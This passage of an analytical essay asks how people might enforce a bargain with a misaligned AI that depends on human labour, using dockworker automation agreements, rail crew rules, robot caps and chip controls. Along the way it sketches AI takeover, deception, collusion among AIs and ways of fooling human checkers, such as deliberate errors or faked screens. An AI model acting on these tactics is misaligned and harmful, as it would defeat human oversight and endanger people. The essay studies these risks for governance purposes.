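Dockworkers on the West Coast of the United States once made a bargain of this kind. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that kept many people in work. For many goods, a sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. Each hold usually had eight workers, and four rested while four worked. When cargo arrived on a pallet, workers had to unload it onto the dock and load it onto a second pallet before a crane could lift it aboard. According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the union concluded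 in 1957 that change was inevitable and decided to let employers buy out the rules.

The two sides signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* on 18 October 1960. It gave employers the right to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and hire only as many people as a job required. The minimum number of workers in the hold fell from eight to four, with extra workers for cargo moved by hand. The weight limit now applied only where crews still worked in the old way.

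In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had already collected, this came to $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and for death and disability benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the hours of work, but not if a decline in trade did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) adds that the settlement banned layoffs caused by automation.

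Only fully registered dockworkers received these benefits. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, partially registered workers, known as B men, and casual workers did much of the work in the hold, where the pace rose most. Carlsson reports in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that more than a third of the registered workers voted against the deal. He also puts the shipping industry's savings at about $200 million by 1966, so the workers received roughly 15 cents for every dollar saved. The employers clearly made a good bargain, though Carlsson is a critic of the agreement and the savings are hard to measure.

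They also kept it, and the income guarantee cost them little because trade boomed. Hours worked on the docks rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, according to Keesling's figures. The fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended, and the union paid most of it out at $1,200 a worker. A new contract raised the lump sum for retiring workers to $13,000 but dropped the income guarantee.

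The dockworkers lost their income guarantee just before shipping containers greatly reduced the need for their labour. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the labour needed for a ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 afterwards. By 1977 total hours had fallen to 12 million, less than half the 1966 level.

The longshore workers won back a pay guarantee by striking. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) describes a 134-day stoppage in 1971 and 1972, the longest dock strike in the country's history up to then. The strike won fully registered workers a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, and others 18 hours. The employers kept paying for the right to mechanise. Keesling reports that they put $6.9 million a year into the fund under the 1966 contract. In 1973 they agreed to pay $6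 million a year towards the pay guarantee, in return for terms that included freedom to bring in labour-saving machines. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as a landmark in a letter about a Los Angeles terminal.

### Who would enforce a bargain with an AI

Several things held the dock employers to their word. Trustees from both sides looked after the fund. Disputes that the two sides could not settle went to an arbitrator, a post Sam Kagel held from 1948 to 2003 (Kagel 2005, *Interview with Sam Kagel*). Either side could also turn to the federal courts, which gained the power to enforce labour contracts in 1947. The union promised not to strike while the agreement lasted, and the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day if it broke that promise. But the union could strike once a contract ran out, and the employers knew they would need a new one.

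The courts and the government were independent of both sides, so they sometimes ruled against the workers. In 1971 a court ordered the strikers back to work for 80 days. After the strike, a federal board cut their first pay rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and a judge struck down clauses that reserved some container work for the union.

These protections relied on people the employers did not control. A trust fund protects workers only if banks obey the trustees, and a court order only if police enforce it. An AI that still needed workers might face similar limits, since a government could seize its data centres if it broke a contract. Once it had robots, an army and control of the banks, it could ignore the courts, and only another power with its own machines and weapons could force it to keep the contract.

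The dockworkers also remained necessary. Even in 1977 the ports needed 12 million hours of their labour, enough for a strike to close the coast's ports. Their case is good evidence that a group can sell its control over automation and get paid, but we can learn little from it about a group whose work is about to become worthless, because the dockworkers could bargain again.

### Payment in advance and assets the AI cannot seize

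Instead of paying 20 a year for ever, an AI could pay about 92 a year for the five years in which it needed people, so that they wouldn't have to trust it to keep paying afterwards. The total would still be worth 400, and the AI would still gain, because each year's labour is worth 100 to it. Paying year by year also protects the AI, because if it paid the whole 400 on the first day, people could keep the money and go on strike the next day.

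An AI strong enough to stop paying may also be strong enough to take back what it has paid. People who had saved the 92 a year as money, land or shares would keep it only as long as the AI respected their ownership. The AI could not take back medical treatment or anything else they had already used, or knowledge they had copied widely. Technology for defending themselves might be the most useful payment, but people would need to check it for hidden weaknesses, such as those the AI plants in robot software in Shulman's scenario.

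People might therefore ask for something they could use to hurt the AI later. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes gain by giving up part of its new strength, because this removes its rivals' reason to attack. European powers used to do this by letting their neighbours make matching gains. An AI might similarly let people keep weapons that could destroy its chip factories, or accept legal limits on automation.

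To protect the promise, such a weapon would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 400. If it could destroy factories worth 1,000, it would deter the AI only while there was more than a 40 per cent chance that it would work and that people would use it. People might hesitate to use it, since the AI could retaliate. The AI would also have a strong incentive to disable the weapon, and would get better at this every year. If the chance fell to 30 per cent, the AI would expect to lose 300 by breaking its promise and to save 400. The most serious objection to relying on any fixed asset is that people would have to judge today what a much more capable AI could not defeat later.

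### Enforcement by other AIs and by law

If there were many AI systems, they would have to make agreements among themselves, and they might be able to punish one that had cheated people by refusing to deal with it. They could also have a selfish reason to protect the weak, since an AI that expected newer systems to overtake it might want a general rule against robbing anyone who has fallen behind.

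But AI systems could follow such a rule among themselves without extending it to people. They could also divide what they took from people. If ten systems shared the 313 that people were owed after year five, each would get about 31 for doing nothing, while punishing the others would take resources and be dangerous. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems settle their rivalry by merging, and people gain nothing from there having been two. Enforcement by other AIs looks much more promising if at least one powerful system wants what its developers intended, but then people would have a protector even without a bargain.

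Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, mainly to protect humans. People can now switch off or retrain an AI at any time, so an AI with different goals may have little to lose by rebelling. People who expect a rebellion, in turn, have a reason to strike first. An AI that could earn money and keep it would have a lawful way to pursue its goals. Trade would also consist of many small exchanges, so neither side would have to risk everything on one promise.

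An AI cannot trust people either, a part of the problem that this guarantee addresses and the others mostly neglect. A promise not to switch it off after it finishes its work is hard to believe if no court would enforce that promise.

Whether the AI would keep respecting people's rights depends on how much it gained from trade. If trade brought it 5 a year, continuing would be worth 100 at a 5 per cent discount rate, and it would not stop trading to seize property worth 80. If trade brought it only 3 a year, continuing would be worth 60, and it would gain more by seizing the property. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Since an AI's computing power is limited, it may gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on what it does best.

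Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a sound reason to expect that some trade will remain possible, but not that people would earn enough to live on. If the land that feeds a worker could instead hold solar panels worth more than her work, the AI would gain by taking the land. It would also need courts less as it came to control the police. Giving the AI legal rights could even shorten its dependence on people, because an AI that may own property can buy robots openly. Such rights are most useful while people are still worth trading with, so they could make the period of dependence more peaceful without protecting anyone after it.

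Goldstein has separately applied the bargaining theory of war to AI. He thinks commitment problems are especially likely because an AI's abilities could rise in sudden jumps. His remedies include better measurement of those abilities, a cap on how fast they improve, and a role for AI systems in democratic politics. A cap would address Powell's condition directly by making the shift in power in any one year smaller. But governments would find it hard to enforce if their rivals did not accept the same limit.

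### An AI that values keeping its word

None of these devices would be necessary if the AI kept promises for their own sake. Developers already train AI systems to be honest, and a system could come to care about goals they never intended while still refusing to break an agreement. If people thought there was a chance *q* that it was like this, the promise would be worth

87 + 313 × *q*

to them. Suppose they could get something worth 200 by refusing the deal. They should accept it if *q* is above about 36 per cent.

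*q* is hard to estimate because an AI that planned to cheat would keep every small promise while it still needed people. Even a perfect record over five years would not prove that it would keep its word afterwards. Researchers might learn more by examining the system's inner workings, or by testing it in situations where it believed it could cheat safely. But methods good enough to confirm that it would keep its word under all conditions could probably also have revealed that its goals were wrong. The AI might also build a successor that did not consider itself bound, or follow the exact wording of an agreement in a way that nobody wanted. For instance, it could honour a promise to keep people alive by keeping only a few thousand, in confinement.

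An honest AI could not easily prove that it was honest, so people might refuse its offer and fight even though it would have kept the bargain. It would therefore have reason to help researchers inspect it and to accept limits that a dishonest AI would resist. However, a dishonest AI might also accept those limits if it expected to escape them later.

### Opportunities that close early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will end up with power. In their example, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Each country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them, but once one country has won, it has no reason to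 sign such an agreement.

The preference depends on diminishing returns. If the value of resources grows with the square root of the amount, a certain fifth is worth about 45 per cent as much as everything, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 20 per cent as much. Most people would probably choose the certain share, since nobody needs a whole planet to live well. But a misaligned AI might want as many copies of something as possible and value each copy equally, in which case it would see no difference between the two offers. People would then have to offer it a share larger than its chance of winning a fight.

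An early agreement is easier to sign, but the winner will still be tempted to break it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the two countries would have to bind themselves, so they would still need some kind of guarantee. If they can't find one, the country that is behind may be tempted to attack. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

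Early action also matters because treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would speed this up very much. They recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries now, to prevent a few people or one country from gaining extreme power. This could also help against a misaligned AI, since several governments would each control something it needed. Within a country, nearly everyone might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but those who later expect to gain from AI will have more reason and more power to object.

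One argument for waiting is that a promise nobody can check today might become believable in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to produce better ways of verifying and enforcing agreements. But the labour people could offer in exchange would lose value in the meantime. If a reliable method arrived four years into the five-year example, people would have work worth 95 left to trade, and a year later they would have none.

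## Keeping human workers necessary on purpose

Governments could try to extend the period of dependence by law. They could cap the number or ability of robots, reserve particular jobs for people, or regulate the chip supply chain before any crisis begins. If an AI would otherwise need human labour for five more years, a rule that kept machines out of some of the work for another ten would give people fifteen years to enforce a promise or find out what the AI wants.

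### Caps, reserved jobs and chip controls

A cap on general-purpose robots would delay an AI that broke it, because the AI would still have to build most of the robots it needed to replace human workers. On the earlier rough estimate, it would need 5 million capable robots to replace 20 million workers. If the number of robots doubled every year, reaching 5 million would take about 2.3 years from a cap of 1 million and 5.6 years from a cap of 100,000. Making the cap ten times stricter therefore adds only about 3.3 years.

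The cap would have to count all robots, regardless of their software. If Cotra is right that software holds today's humanoids back more than their bodies do, an update could make a warehouse of clumsy robots capable overnight. Governments could also limit what robots may be used for, for instance by banning their use in building or repairing other robots.

An AI prepared to kill everyone and rebuild slowly might need far fewer robots at the start. Some people think a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots would be enough. Fifty robots would have to double almost 17 times to reach 5 million, which would take almost 17 years at one doubling a year. If chips failed at random after six years on average, only about 6 per cent of the AI's chips would still work by then. A strict cap would make this plan very risky for the AI, but would not rule it out.

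Reserving jobs means allowing only people to do certain steps in power, chip making or robot production. These should be steps that no other site can make up for, such as a stage of chip making. The law would have to keep away robots that could do the work, as well as require human workers, because an AI that had taken over could ignore the law and switch on any such robots in the next building. Even if people did all the physical work at power plants and no such robots existed, Cotra allows that AI systems might find a creative way to keep the grid going.

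Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the concentrated chip supply chain offers protection mainly by making it possible to regulate AI in advance. He imagined the United States and its allies requiring government safety inspections before a company could start a training run much larger than earlier ones. Inspections would delay dangerous AI, but they would prolong its need for human workers only if regulators also limited automation in chip factories or the supply of chips for running robots. Shulman warned that officials might set the wrong standard, or lower it for fear of a future competitor.

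The entries in this table are judgements about what each proposal would take.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | How to check compliance | What would show it was failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cap | The United States, China and every other country that could make robots in large numbers | Register each robot, inspect factories, and compare sales of motors and hands with the number of registered robots | Parts go missing, exemptions multiply, or robots start repairing robots |
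| Reserved jobs | The governments of countries with essential sites | Visit without warning, check payrolls, and ask workers to step away for a trial period | Sites run normally without the workers |
| Chip controls | The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and China as its own chip industry improves | Track chip sales, inspect large data centres and monitor their electricity use | Chips disappear, or developers get the same abilities from far fewer chips |

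Chip controls would be the easiest to enforce, since only ASML sells the most advanced chip-printing machines. A cap on robots would be much harder to enforce, because many countries can make motors and gears, which have thousands of harmless uses.

### Two-person train crews

Some industries already have rules that require human work. These rules give some idea of how such requirements work and how long they last, though nobody designed them to guard against misaligned AI.

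Average train crews in the United States shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). In 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, proposed a minimum crew size in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019, saying accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Another court threw out that decision in 2021. The present minimum-crew rule took effect in June 2024, almost eleven years after the accident.

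The rule requires two crew members by default, but it has many exceptions. It does not cover trains run by remote control. Smaller railways can start one-person operations without hazardous materials by notifying the FRA. They can also continue one-person operations they had already run for two years, even with hazardous cargo. The largest railways need approval for any one-person crew. They must submit a detailed risk assessment, go through a 60-day public comment period, and show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. If the FRA approves, they must report safety data every year.

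The main cost is the second worker's pay. The railways argued that the FRA had ignored what they would save by switching to one-person crews. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the court discounted their predicted costs, partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews. Critics, including the National Taxpayers Union in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, say no substantial data show that safety requires two people. The court replied that a regulator can act before it has statistical proof, because major accidents are rare but can be catastrophic. Anyone proposing a robot cap would need to rely on the same reasoning, since nobody can collect statistics on AI takeovers.

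The judges upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The train workers' union BLET praised the Trump administration for defending the rule, which the FRA had issued under President Biden, so support for required human work can survive a change of government. On 25 September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups were asking the full court to rehear the case.

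The rule is a seriously flawed model for prolonging dependence, because a rule based on ordinary safety would tend to let employers stop using people just as machines became able to replace them, which is when an AI's dependence would matter most. The FRA identified eight of a conductor's safety functions that the newest automatic train control does not perform. Once machines can perform all eight, a railway will find it much easier to show that one person is as safe as two.

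### Automation limits at the ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts got their limits through a contract, as the West Coast union had in 1960. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group USMX agreed to terms that run until 30 September 2030. The terms cover 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

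The contract requires at least one ILA worker for each crane that stacks containers in the yard, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. That worker may be remote if they oversee the whole move. Employers may not operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control or give clerical work to AI. The previous contract, from 2018, banned fully automated terminals and equipment, and USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps the 2018 terms except where it changes them.

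The deal gives ILA members less than the "full protection against automation" that the union claims. Fortune (2025) reports that ports gained more freedom to introduce new technology. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers promised to add one job per semi-automated crane, which is still less labour than the work would take without automation. The Port of Virginia had 116 such cranes and planned to add 36 more.

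Under USMX's *Master Contract*, the top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 over six years, and reached $54 in October 2026. At that rate, keeping one worker at a crane for every hour of the year would cost about $473,000 before overtime and benefits, or about $17 million for Virginia's 36 new cranes. The cost of slower ports is harder to measure, because American ports' poor efficiency rankings reflect congestion and delays inland as well as limits on labour.

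Enforcement has already proved difficult. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, alleging that its terminal operator had breached the contract by installing automated cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. The authority said it was not bound by the contract because the operator was the employer. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, mainly on technical grounds (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The union can file again, but the cranes are already installed. A law that reserved jobs for people would have to bind whoever owned or controlled the machines, or an AI company could avoid it by setting up a separate firm.

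Washington State has instead restricted public spending. In March 2026 it made permanent a ban on public funding for automated port equipment, according to Chirls in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation*. The ban covers equipment that people operate or monitor remotely, even if they can take over, which closes a loophole in many automation rules. Ports can still buy the machines with private money.

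### When a required job becomes a formality

A truck gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, shows that a person whose involvement is required may do little work. The gate processes trucks automatically and had reportedly done so since 2008. The ILA, the dockworkers' union, complained about it in 2024. The 2018 contract defined full automation as involving no human interaction. ILA members manually checked the gate's work, so it apparently counted as semi-automated and could be legal, according to FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?*. The definition did not require these checks to be useful, though they may have been.

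A regulator could measure how often human checkers change the outcome. If they correct one truck in 50, the port would soon have problems without them. If they correct one in 100,000, it could probably operate without them for months. But a misaligned AI could make deliberate mistakes to keep the correction rate high, so the regulator would also need trials in which the checkers stepped away and someone outside the AI's control examined the failures.

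Labor Notes reports that the new crane jobs in New Jersey involve maintaining the equipment rather than operating it. This shift may increase an AI's dependence on human workers. An automated crane still stops when a motor burns out, and if no robot can replace the motor, the mechanic matters more than the operator did. A regulator trying to prolong dependence might therefore protect different jobs than a union would, since a union has good reasons to defend the work that employs most of its members.

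### The pressure to automate anyway

A robot cap would become more expensive as robots improved. Davidson and Hadshar put the work of each capable robot at $240,000 a year. At that rate, keeping a million robots out of use would forgo up to $240 billion of work a year, though each robot would be worth less once there were many. Some of that work would be dangerous, so people would be injured or killed doing jobs that machines could have done. Voters would see the lost output, injuries and deaths every year, but would struggle to tell whether the cap was working or had never been needed.

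Cotra doubts that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable of it. She points out that the industry is lightly regulated, likes new technology and already automates as much of its own research as it can. If suppliers moved too slowly, AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the chain by then, which would make the latest ones quick to install.

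This is a good reason to expect little delay from existing rules. It is a weaker argument against a law aimed at the AI supply chain, because part of her argument depends on light regulation, which such a law would end. Timing is a bigger problem. The train crew rule took almost eleven years after the accident that prompted it, and Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. A government that waited for an accident might finish its law too late.

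Countries would also be tempted to cheat. A country with a fifth as much industry as its rivals combined would catch up with them in less than five years if it ignored the cap and doubled its industry every two years while theirs stayed level. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in expanding industry this way, and could win industrial dominance even after losing the race to advanced AI. One plausible reason is that these governments can override unions, local objections and planning laws. Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological lead, enough for military dominance.

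If Davidson and MacAskill are right, a cap that only democracies obeyed could move robot production to countries where workers are least free to refuse. It would also miss much of today's production, because AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, is in Shanghai. But an authoritarian ruler has as much to lose from a misaligned AI as anybody else. Shulman thinks all the major powers have an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing their governments, and that they would need credible assurances about one another's conduct. The case for a cap is therefore much stronger if China and the United States both accept inspections. Without inspections, each would have to trust the other not to build robots in secret, with military dominance at stake.

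### Workers who can be deceived or coerced

Keeping human workers necessary protects people only if those workers know there is something to refuse. If an AI concealed its aims, as in Shulman's central scenario, the required jobs would give it more willing workers.

The rule could still help by delaying the robots, even if every worker was deceived, because somebody might discover the plot in the extra time. This benefit lasts only while someone enforces the rule. An AI that could force workers to keep working might also be able to force inspectors to ignore violations, or the government to repeal the law.

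Workers would be more likely to refuse if they had information that the AI could not alter and the authority to stop the machinery. A former train driver told the FRA about a child on the track who did not respond to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to warn the child, and the driver credited him with saving the child's life. The conductor could see the track for himself, but if he had been relying on a screen controlled by a misaligned AI, he might have seen an empty track.

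A rule could require two people to approve each important step. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being deceived or coerced, and those chances were independent, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. If they always failed together, for example because they relied on the same reports, that figure would rise to 10 per cent and the second person would add no protection. The two should therefore have different employers and sources of information, and preferably live in different countries, so that a single threat or compromised system could not reach both. The reserved workforce should also be large, so that it is harder to threaten.

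### Buying time or relying on dependence

Some people might want a cap so that researchers have time to check whether AI is safe. Others might hope to keep AI dependent on human workers permanently, so that nobody has to know whether it is safe. These aims call for different rules, and permanent dependence is much harder to achieve. If a cap had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. In practice, the yearly risk would probably rise as robots became more valuable and AI became better at finding ways around the rules.

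A long cap could also make the end of dependence more sudden, because AI systems could keep improving robot designs in simulations while factories were barred from building them. If the doubling time fell from two years to six months during the cap, five doublings after the cap ended would take two and a half years instead of ten. A government that capped robots would therefore have reason to slow AI development too, and could use Shulman's chip controls to do so.

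A cap meant to gain time needs a condition for lifting it. The port contract ends on a fixed date, regardless of what people have learned by then. The train crew rule is a better model because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use fewer people. Under a similar rule for robots, a company might have to show that the AI controlling them would not turn against people even when it no longer needed human workers. Nobody yet has a test that could prove this. If researchers failed to develop one, a government would have to lift the cap without proof or keep renewing it, and each renewal would make people's safety depend more on the cap.
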